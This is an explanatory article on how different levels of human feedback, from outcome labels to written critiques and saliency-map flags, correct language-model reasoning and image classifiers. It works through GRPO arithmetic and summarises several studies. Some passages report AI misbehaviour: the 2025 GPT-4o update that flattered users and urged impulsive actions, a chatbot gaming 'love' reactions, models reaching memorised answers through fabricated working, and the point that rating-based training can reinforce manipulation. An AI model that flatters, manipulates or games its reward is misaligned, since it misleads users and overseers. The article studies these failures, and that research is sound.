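# Which level of detail in human feedback best corrects a model's reasoning

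## What kinds of feedback can a person give on a model's reasoning?

In machine learning, human feedback is any judgement, correction or comment from a person that developers use to change how a model behaves. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person can give feedback on the reasoning as well as the answer. The person can reject the answer, point to a faulty line, object to the kind of evidence the model relied on, or write a paragraph about what went wrong. These options differ considerably in how long they take and how much developers can learn from them.

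There is no standard list of feedback types. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions. These include how much behaviour the feedback refers to (one step, a segment, a whole episode, or the model's conduct in general), whether it concerns one instance or a feature that recurs across instances, and how many options the person can choose from. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses six types, including ratings, demonstrations and corrections. Five kinds are enough to compare levels of detail, and a single arithmetic mistake can illustrate how they differ.

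### Five kinds of feedback on one solution

A shop sells pens at 3 pounds each and takes a quarter off the bill. Twelve pens come to 36 pounds, a quarter of that is 9, and the customer pays 27. A model writes this instead:

1. 12 × 3 = 32
2. A quarter of 32 is 5
3. 32 − 5 = 27

The total is 4 pounds too low and the discount is 4 pounds too small, so the two errors cancel and the answer is right. The table lists the five kinds of feedback, with step labels in their own row because so much research concerns them.

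| Kind | What the overseer provides | On the pens solution |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | A mark saying only whether the final answer or whole output is right, or which of two is better | "Correct" |
| Per-example flag | A yes/no mark that something is wrong with one case or its reasoning, without where or why | "Something is wrong here" |
| Span annotation | A mark on a stretch of text or a region of an image | In the output, "32" in line 1 and "5" in line 2. In the question, "12", "3 pounds" and "a quarter off", as the evidence to use |
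| Step label (a form of span annotation) | A mark on one step of written reasoning saying whether it is correct | Line 1 wrong, line 2 wrong, line 3 right |
| Concept label | A judgement about a human-understandable feature: it is present in this case, or the model should not rely on it | "Discount: present", or "Do not rely on having seen this question before" |
| Written critique | Ordinary language saying what is wrong and often how to fix it | "12 × 3 is 36, and a quarter of 36 is 9, so line 3 should read 36 − 9 = 27. The answer stands" |

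The outcome label here is accurate because it covers only the answer, 27, which is the correct price. The per-example flag is also a single yes or no, but the overseer uses it to judge the whole case, so the two marks disagree. For step labels, annotators need a rule for steps like line 3, which subtracts correctly but uses two wrong numbers. The step label in the table covers only the subtraction. When an overseer marks evidence in the question, as in the third row, the span annotation is an input highlight.

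A concept label can apply even to arithmetic. The two slips in this example cancel exactly, which is a little suspicious. The model may have seen the question in its training data, recalled the answer 27, and filled in lines that lead there. An overseer who suspects this can use a concept label to object to the recall, which marking line 1 or line 2 would not address. However, telling the model not to rely on familiar questions would not correct the 12 × 3 slip.

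### How feedback changes a model

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that a set of example texts becomes more probable. For the pens question, the example would be an error-free solution written by the overseer, or by the model after a correction. An outcome label contains no such text, so in fine-tuning it can only be used to select examples from the model's own solutions. Developers train on the solutions that reached the right answer, including the faulty pens solution.

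Asking a person about every output is slow, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns from people's judgements to score outputs. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish judgements that people supply case by case from reusable evaluators such as reward models, which apply the same standard to many outputs. A reward model can score the complete response or, if it is a process reward model, each step. Either way, its score is what *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls a proxy for a true objective that is hard to specify exactly. Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars* that developers can use the scores without changing the weights of the model being scored, by generating several answers and keeping the best one.

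More often the scores go into reinforcement learning, where the model makes attempts and training raises the probability of the attempts that score well. In mathematics a program can often supply the score by comparing the answer with a known one. The standard setting, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes it, attaches the reward to the complete response. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, takes several attempts at the same question and gives each an advantage:

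advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage pushes up the probability of the tokens in that attempt, and a negative one pushes it down. Suppose the model tries the pens question four times. The first attempt is clean and reaches 27. The second is the solution above. The third contains only the first slip (12 × 3 = 32, a quarter of 32 is 8, 32 − 8 = 24), and the fourth takes off 3 pounds and gets 33. With outcome labels as rewards, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. So the solution with two slips, including its "12 × 3 = 32", gets the same upward push as the clean one, while the solution with one slip gets pushed down. Slips rarely cancel, so over many questions the habit of writing 32 should be pushed down more often than up, even though the label rewards it on this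 question.

In direct editing, a person changes the model itself instead of giving it training examples. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorts email into categories such as work and personal. It shows the user which words count towards each category and by how much, and the user can raise or lower a word's importance. This is possible because the text classifier is simple enough to have an adjustable number for each word. Nobody can give an overseer an equivalent number to adjust for 12 × 3 in a language model with billions of weights.

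The remaining route is revision within a conversation. The overseer's comment joins the text in front of the model, the model tries again, and the weights stay as they were. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from AIME 2025, a hard American school competition. The model, GPT-5.4 Nano, had the right strategy but counted a boundary case twice in step 5. A critique that only called the answer wrong and suggested another counting approach led the model to abandon its sound strategy and make a new error. A critique that approved steps 1 to 4 and named the double count led it to repair step 5 and reach the right answer. (Both critiques came from automated methods, and this is one chosen example, not a measurement.)

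A correction made in conversation lasts only as long as the conversation. In their survey of language feedback, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish feedback mainly by how long its effect lasts. The same sentence can redirect one attempt or, through training, alter every later one.

### The answer, the written reasoning and the features underneath

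Feedback can change a model's answer, its written reasoning, or the features it actually computes with, and changing one doesn't necessarily change the others. In the pens question, the answer needs no change, but all three lines of the written reasoning do, since line 3 has to become 36 − 9 = 27 once the first two are right. What needs to change in the features depends on how the model got 27, which the written lines may not show. If the model recalled the number, training it to write "12 × 3 = 36" would improve the written reasoning but leave the recall in place. The model might then give the wrong price for thirteen pens, even with neat working.

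The clearest examples of models using the wrong features come from image classifiers. Teso and colleagues describe models that rely on watermarks that happen to correlate with the right category in the training images. A feature like this is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. The model scores well in training but does badly on images without the watermark. An ordinary image classifier doesn't output its reasoning, so the overseer needs another way to see what it relied on, such as a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the output.

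### What an hour of the overseer's time buys

*Corrective leverage* is the reduction in a model's faults per hour of the overseer's time. Crude feedback can have more leverage because it takes less time to give. If, hypothetically, an outcome label takes five seconds and a written critique takes two minutes, an overseer can give 720 labels or 30 critiques in an hour. Each critique then has to remove 24 times as many faults as a label to have the same leverage. Critiques may well do so, but it's a demanding standard, and an experiment that compares one label with one critique does not test it.

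*Coverage* is the share of failures that a kind of feedback can express. Outcome labels cover wrong answers but miss bad reasoning that reaches a right one. Metz and colleagues list a related quality, expressiveness, but define it as how well the feedback conveys what the person intends. They list ease separately, and corrective leverage depends on both.

*Reach* is the number of other cases that one piece of feedback changes. A critique in a single conversation has a reach of zero, unless someone stores it for later use. The same critique in a training set might change thousands of answers, and a concept label could in principle affect every case where the concept appears.

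Some faults can't be marked with any of the detailed kinds of feedback. An *unlocalized failure* is one that the overseer can notice, or suffer from, but cannot tie to a step, a span or a concept. For example, a shop owner might find that a model's quotes came out slightly low over a month, but be unable to say where the reasoning went wrong because each quote looked fine on inspection.

### Counting the bits

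We can compare kinds of feedback by how much information each can carry. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, and reaches that maximum only when all the options are equally likely. An outcome label has two options, so it carries at most 1 bit. If the model is right nine times in ten, the label is mostly predictable and carries about 0.47 bits on average.

Identifying the first error in a ten-step solution, or saying there is none, gives 11 options and at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. A separate binary label on each step allows 1,024 patterns, or 10 bits. Marking one unbroken stretch of a 100-word solution, or nothing, gives 5,051 options, or about 12.3 bits. A 20-word critique drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can carry at most about 266 bits, but the true figure is far lower because English is predictable.

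Counting bits measures how much information the overseer sends, but not how many cases that information affects. For example, an outcome label, a per-example flag and a yes/no concept label each carry at most 1 bit, but the concept label may apply to thousands of cases.

Outcome labels supply very little information in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Fine-tuning on worked solutions supplies information with every token, perhaps a thousand times as much as outcome labels for the same length of text.

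Feedback that carries more bits does not always correct a model more. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning on worked solutions, which carry more bits, with reinforcement learning from a right-or-wrong reward. Training could adjust only 13 numbers in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which began at 76 per cent on a set of school word problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 91 per cent, and fine-tuning raised it to 83. The paper's explanation is that a worked solution mixes what matters with incidental wording, and training has no way to separate the two, whereas a reward correlates only with what leads to success. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an avowedly speculative essay, makes much the same argument. The result holds for very small updates, and fine-tuning needed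 updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match it.

Feedback from people can also lose its advantage in other ways, most simply when the labels are wrong. If half of all steps are faulty and an annotator mislabels 11 per cent of them at random, each step label carries only half a bit, so the ten labels above carry 5 bits instead of 10. Finer judgements are often harder to make. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-grained criteria give their full benefit only when the evaluator can apply them reliably.

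The training method may also discard information in the feedback. In process supervision, as Tayal and colleagues describe it, training keeps a score for each step but not the explanation for it, so the careful critique of the pens solution is reduced to "wrong, wrong, right".

A model may learn little from written feedback even when its training keeps the words. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained a small language model on logic puzzles called Knights and Knaves, with a larger model writing the critiques. Reinforcement learning on the reward alone brought first-try accuracy to 0.373. When the critique was simply added to the conversation before a second attempt, first-try accuracy was 0.352, so seeing critiques throughout training helped the model answer without them no more than the reward alone did. Two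 methods designed to make the model learn from the critiques did far better. Training it to produce on the first try what it had written after a critique brought accuracy to 0.802, and training it to predict the critique itself brought accuracy to 0.880. Simply adding the critique did work on another of their puzzles, Binary Matrix, where it raised accuracy from 0.125 to 0.950.

Finally, the feedback format may give the overseer no way to report the fault. Suppose the model recalls the answer to a familiar question and writes ten correct steps to fit it. An overseer who can only label steps will accurately mark all ten as correct, but those labels won't show that the model recalled the answer.

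## What can a label on the final answer correct?

Developers who train language models on mathematics mostly rely on outcome labels because a program can check answers automatically. GRPO, introduced above, turns these labels into advantages by comparing attempts at the same problem, and newer methods still build on it. For example, *DRACO* (2026) divides the credit for a long task among its steps, but uses plain GRPO when its grader cites no step.

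### One mark for every token

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a right answer with bad working. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the right answer, 12. Suppose a model makes four attempts at this problem, and the second contains the false statement about days (the other three attempts are invented).

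| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 a day, 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 a day, "2 days in a day", 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 a day, 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 a day, 6 + 2 = 8 | 8 | 0 | −1.73 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so an attempt with the right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = +0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for rewards that depend only on the finished output. Training therefore reinforces the nonsense in attempt 2 as strongly as the sound lines around it, and makes the correct "3 × 2 = 6" in attempt 4 less likely. *TACO* (2026) describes the same problem in models that use tools, where training penalises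 a correct early call if a later one spoils the answer.

Some of these misplaced pushes cancel. The line "3 × 2 = 6" appears in all four attempts, so it gets three pushes of +0.58 and one of −1.73, which add up to zero. The line "6 + 2 = 8" appears only in the failed attempt, so training pushes it down. More generally, let p be the share of attempts that are right, and suppose a step appears in a share r of the right attempts and a share w of the wrong ones. If we treat the step as the same thing wherever it appears, the formula for the advantage gives an average push of

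√(p(1 − p)) × (r − w)

An outcome label discourages a step only if the step is more common in wrong attempts than in right ones. The line about two days in a day appears in a third of the right attempts and none of the wrong ones, so training on this problem makes it more likely. On other problems it would presumably become less likely, like the slips in the pens question. But a fault that doesn't affect the answer is, on average, equally common in right and wrong attempts (r = w), so training doesn't correct it.

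The push is also zero when p is 1. If all four attempts had reached 12, every advantage would have been zero and the bad line would have stayed as likely as before. A single success among eight attempts, however, gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65. If that success was a fluke, training reinforces it much more strongly than a sound solution to an easy problem.

### A 2022 comparison on school maths

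Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome-based and process-based training using a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. For outcome-based training, they first prompted the model with five worked examples and had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem. They then fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer and repeated the cycle. This is simpler than GRPO because it discards wrong attempts instead of training the model to make them less likely. For process-based training, the model learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with the dataset.

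They also trained two reward models. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process reward model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Its labels came from people who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 of the model's solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps. The process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model, so it had also learned from outcome labels.

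The table gives the main results. Trace error is the share of right answers whose working contains at least one wrong step. Two people rated each solution. The lower end of each range includes only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the upper end includes those in which either rater did.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen from 96 | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
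|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Reinforcement learning against the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
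| Written solutions, then the same | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Written solutions, then reinforcement learning against the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Final-answer error was about the same for every kind of feedback, even though an outcome label takes one to four tokens per question and a written solution takes hundreds. Trace error, however, was at least 12.4 per cent when the model learned directly from final answers, without written solutions. It fell to 3.8 per cent when training used both written solutions and step labels, and using the process reward model only to choose among solutions gave a similar result.

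The trace-error figures are uncertain, however, because each is based on only about 200 solutions. On the strict count, the gap between 12.4 and 3.8 per cent is roughly four faulty solutions against one. Training against the outcome reward model instead of final answers cut the average from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent, but the strict count rose slightly, from 2.1 to 2.6, so the whole improvement was in errors that only one rater saw. The raters agreed on 87 per cent of these solutions, but most solutions were sound, so much of that agreement could be chance (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34). On the training data, they agreed on the first mistake 92 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear mistake, while a mistake behind a right answer can be subtle. Human step labels are therefore least reliable on the mistakes that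 outcome labels miss.

The outcome reward model was trained without step labels, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels on 85 per cent of steps and with the outcome labels it was trained to predict on only 77 per cent. To predict the outcome halfway through a solution, a model would have to work out the answer itself. Recognising a bad step is probably easier, and in school maths it is nearly as good a guide, because bad steps rarely lead to right answers. So outcome labels can teach a reward model something about steps if it is trained on enough solutions. When a model was trained first on written solutions and then with this reward model, its trace error was 3.4 per cent, about the same as with the reward model trained on human step labels. But the written solutions are themselves detailed human feedback, and Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may not extend beyond maths.

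Fewer errors in the working helped in one test but not clearly in another. When the models could decline to answer 30 per cent of the questions, those trained on written solutions cut their final-answer error to about a fifth, while the model trained on final answers cut its error to about a third. On harder pre-algebra problems from another dataset, every model got 63 to 68 per cent wrong, with no clear pattern by type of feedback.

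### How often bad reasoning reaches the right answer

More recent estimates of how often right answers come with flawed reasoning vary widely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check models' solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, against reference solutions. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. The paper also used Gemini to assess models that judge which of two replies to a prompt is better and write a critique explaining the verdict, by comparing their critiques with ones written by people. Among right verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26 per cent of cases for Gemini itself, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for RM-R1, a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters.

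Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model has sound grounds for its answer in a share s of cases, and otherwise guesses at random among k possible answers. The share of its right answers that are lucky is

((1 − s) ÷ k) ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

If s is 0.6, a quarter of the right answers are lucky when there are two options, but fewer than one in a thousand are when there are 1,000. With two options, the same model implies that if a share f of a judge's right verdicts come with flawed critiques, the judge should be right 1 ÷ (1 + f) of the time. This predicts accuracies of 79, 75 and 69 per cent for the three judges above. They scored 82, 80 and 65 per cent on the same dataset, so guessing explains the figures reasonably well. However, "flawed" here means that the critique failed to match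 a person's main points, so a sound objection that the person didn't think of would count as a flaw.

Other researchers find far more bad reasoning in maths. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found it in 20 to 40 per cent of right answers from three language models. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, judged 18.2 per cent of the steps in right-answer solutions to be wrong. Differences between the models and problems probably account for part of the gap. Xie and colleagues used Qwen3-8B with its extended thinking turned off, which gets 87 per cent of MATH-500 right but got only 39 per cent of their sample of harder training problems right. When a model often cannot solve the problem properly, it has more chances to reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

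The judges differ too. Gemini had a reference solution, whereas Ding and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to look for unreliable reasoning. They note that many automatic judges are too critical and flag trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. Some of Qwen3-32B's flags must be false alarms, but probably not most, because penalising the flagged solutions in training improved scores on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition.

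The number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation either. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, yet *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports many right answers there with unsound working. Four annotators studied a small model trained on outcome rewards and sorted its flawed solutions into six types. Some involved numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Others were "miracle steps", where the correct result suddenly appears after confused working.

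To find out where the miracle steps came from, the researchers had the model give its 64 most likely answers without any working. These included the right answer for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps, against 63 per cent of the problems with other kinds of flaw. They conclude that the model had probably memorised some answers. A large range of possible answers makes blind guessing unlikely to succeed, but it doesn't prevent the model from recalling an answer it has memorised.

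Stronger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues took 32 questions on which all of the small model's right answers had come from flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of the time. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen to be difficult, these rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in general.

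Outcome-only training may not reduce flawed reasoning behind right answers. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that had flawed reasoning stayed at about 30 per cent. Penalising these answers from the start slowed early gains but led to better results later. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that outcome-only training of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, favoured the answer at the expense of the steps. Rewarding only the process often led the model to contradict itself.

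### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Outcome-only training can make a model's reasons worse when there are only two possible answers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models that judge pairs of replies. It split people's written explanations into separate reasons and calculated the share the model also gave, called rationale consistency. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the same reply as the human expert. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that the other reply was too long and left out the product's name, while o3-mini praised the emoji and gave none of the expert's reasons.

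They then trained a judge on outcome labels alone. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and on creative writing from 0.24 to 0.17. The share of its reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. The paper's explanation is that careful checking correlates only weakly with reward. This means checking is almost as common in wrong verdicts as in right ones, so outcome labels do little to preserve it.

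As a remedy, both papers on judges combine the outcome label with human critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a right verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the critique matches the human one. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the outcome reward by a score for the reasons. The table shows how each method affects the advantages in a group of four judgements, assuming a bonus of 1 and a score of 1 or 0 for the reasons.

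| Judgement | Outcome label only | With a bonus | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, good reasons | +1.00 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| Right verdict, bad reasons | +1.00 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| Wrong verdict (two of these) | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

With the bonus, training still makes lucky verdicts more likely, though by less than before, while multiplication gives them no more reward than wrong ones. The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent (the paper reports 64.8, but the seven scores it lists don't average to that). Multiplication raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's average over two benchmarks from 76.8 to 82.9 per cent. It also raised rationale consistency to 0.37 and almost eliminated one-sided praise.

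Both papers' methods need the outcome label. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them. Both methods also need human-written critiques, which most datasets lack. Using critiques where they existed and outcome labels elsewhere did worse than using outcome labels alone, apparently because the two rewards conflicted. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* addresses this with another model, MetaRM, which predicts the bonus for cases without a critique and keeps learning as the judge changes. With human critiques on only half the data, this method did about as well as with critiques on all of it.

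### When an outcome label is enough

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome labels where a reliable and complete measure of success exists. In practice, this means the answer must be easy to check and hard to reach by bad reasoning. School maths comes close to meeting both conditions, at least when the model hasn't seen the questions. Choosing the better of two replies fails the second, because a guess is right half the time.

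A label on the final answer is also inadequate when the user needs more than the answer, because it can't record nonsensical working or missing sources. A pupil who receives a right answer with nonsensical working learns nothing useful. Uesato and colleagues also mention question answering, where people can't easily rely on even a correct answer unless they can see its sources.

Bad behaviour is most worrying when it helps the model score well. For example, if the outcome label is a user's satisfaction rating, a model that manipulates users may get better ratings than an honest one. Manipulation would then be more common in highly rated attempts than in poorly rated ones, and training would make it more frequent. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because they would reinforce the manipulation more consistently.

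## What does flagging individual cases add?

The information a per-example flag adds depends on the question the overseer is answering. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply means "this output is bad", which is close to an outcome label. A flag can also mean "right answer, wrong reason", as it would on the pens solution, or "this case is an exception", where a spurious cue points to the wrong answer. For example, a photograph of a duck in a forest is an exception for a classifier that has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them.

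### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Users supply thumbs ratings for free, but the ratings come without reasons, so training can reinforce behaviour that users never meant to reward.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account shows how much the thumbs ratings alone contributed.

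Before release, the company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the users' reactions were positive. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. If users like flattery, they will reward it through their ratings in training and approve it again in testing, so the test needs some other kind of judgement.

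Ratings can also depend on things that have little to do with quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to attract "love" reactions, which users generally give as they close a conversation. The chatbot learned to say "bye!" more often, sometimes when the user had only typed "ok". More worryingly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations on Claude.ai with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline.

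Thumbs ratings are still useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it can at least help people choose which replies to read closely. OpenAI also kept using similar signals. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides which model answers each question and learns from users' preference rates and measured correctness.

### Asking people about the model's reasons

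In CRAYON, a method for correcting image classifiers, people use flags to judge the model's reasons instead of its answers. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, showed people training images with a saliency map of the classifier and asked one question about each. For bird photographs, they asked whether the strong highlight was mainly on the bird. For a classifier that recognised smiles, they showed the face with only the highlighted areas clearly visible and asked whether people could tell if the person was smiling.

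The study recruited 5,893 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two people judged each image, and the researchers dropped the flag if they disagreed. There were three datasets:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of waterbirds and landbirds, 95 per cent of them on the expected background.
- Biased CelebA has 20,200 faces. Nearly all the people with black hair are smiling, and nearly all those with blond hair are not.
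- The Backgrounds Challenge has about 45,000 images in nine classes, such as dogs and vehicles, and tests the classifier on objects with random backgrounds. Lee and colleagues collected flags for only 10 per cent of the training images.

CRAYON then retrains the classifier with a penalty that depends on the flag. Let M be the original saliency map and M′ the map of the classifier during retraining, each scaled so that its highest value is 1. The penalties, added up over every position in the image, are:

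- after a "yes", M′ × (1 − M)
- after a "no", M′ × M

After a "yes", the classifier is penalized for highlighting places that the original map left dark, and after a "no", for highlighting the same places as before. The usual classification loss is added to both penalties to keep the answers accurate.

Suppose the original map gives 1 to a lake, 0.5 to some reeds, and 0 to both the bird and the sky, and people answer "no". Keeping the same map results in a penalty of 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Moving the whole highlight to the bird reduces the penalty to 0, but so does moving it to the sky. A "no" therefore only rules places out, without showing the classifier where to look as a "yes" does.

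Results on Waterbirds fit this. The "yes" penalty alone brought worst-group accuracy to 67.4 per cent, the "no" penalty alone to 46.6, and the two together to 72.3. However, the "yes" penalty also had 50 times the weight of the "no" penalty, which may account for some of the difference.

The table shows the main results in per cent. The mean is the average accuracy over the four groups, such as waterbirds on land.

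| Method | Waterbirds, worst group (mean) | Biased CelebA, worst group (mean) | Backgrounds Challenge, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 28.4 (72.1) | 32.6 (73.7) | 78.3 |
| More training, no flags | 22.5 (70.2) | 37.8 (71.9) | 77.9 |
| Boxes around the relevant region | 66.4 (85.9) | 33.3 (73.0) | 80.8 |
| CRAYON, flags on saliency maps | 72.3 (85.2) | 83.3 (89.6) | 80.9 |
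| CRAYON, flags on neurons | 69.0 (83.1) | 69.5 (86.8) | 78.6 |
| CRAYON, both | 76.0 (86.0) | 84.4 (90.1) | 81.7 |

On worst-group accuracy, flags on saliency maps beat all five methods that used boxes or pixel-by-pixel maps of the relevant region. The advantage is less clear on the other measures. Boxes gave slightly higher mean accuracy on Waterbirds and nearly the same accuracy on the Backgrounds Challenge. The large gap on Biased CelebA may be partly due to the boxes, which the researchers generated automatically around the eyes and mouth. The boxes also included cheeks and noses, where hair often appears.

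### Why one bit can replace a drawn region

Even on a coarse 7 × 7 grid, a person drawing a region chooses among 2⁴⁹ possibilities, so the drawing could carry up to 49 bits. In CRAYON, the person only confirms or rejects the region highlighted by the saliency map, which takes one bit. A "yes" gives training the equivalent of a full input highlight. This depends on the original classifier sometimes using the right region, because otherwise there would be no good maps to confirm.

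Lee and colleagues suggest another reason why the flags did so well. A drawn region marks each pixel as either inside or outside, while a saliency map assigns degrees of importance, and forcing one to match the other can make the classifier worse. CRAYON avoids this mismatch by using the classifier's own map as the target.

Judging 500 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, which took about 1,000 answers, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.7 per cent and gave 94 per cent of the gain from judging all of them. Using the same maps and answers to retrain ConvNeXt, a different type of image classifier that people had not judged, also raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 66.2 to 76.7 per cent.

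The other version of CRAYON collects feedback on neurons, units that respond to particular visual patterns. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, people saw the three image patches that activated it most and said whether each was relevant, for example whether it showed the bird's body. The researchers removed the neurons with mostly "no" answers (1,034 of about 2,000 on Waterbirds) and retrained the last layer. Flagging a neuron is closer to labeling a concept, since it affects every image in which the pattern appears.

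Giving a single yes or no for each neuron worked nearly as well as flagging saliency maps on Waterbirds, but only once people had judged most of the neurons. It hardly helped on the Backgrounds Challenge, which has nine classes. A pattern that is irrelevant to one class may be important for another, so a single yes or no about the neuron is too crude.

### What if the saliency map is wrong?

People can only judge the reasons the map shows them. If the map highlights the bird but the classifier is using the lake, they will answer "yes" and training will preserve the error.

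CRAYON's maps come from Grad-CAM, which can make this kind of mistake. For each internal feature, Grad-CAM averages the effect on the answer over the whole image, then highlights the places where influential features are active. If a feature only influences the answer where it appears on the lake, Grad-CAM may still highlight it on the bird. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) warns that, because of this averaging, the highlighted places may not be the ones the model used. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) also reports that Grad-CAM can highlight areas that should not be part of the explanation, even though it passes a standard sanity check.

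Retraining could also change the map without changing the reasons behind the classifier's predictions. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) showed that someone with access to a classifier can greatly alter its Grad-CAM maps while its predictions barely change. That manipulation was deliberate, but CRAYON's penalties also act on the map, so a classifier could in principle satisfy them in the same way. The rise in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 28 to 72 per cent is good evidence that this isn't mainly what happened, because a cosmetic change to the maps would not have produced it.

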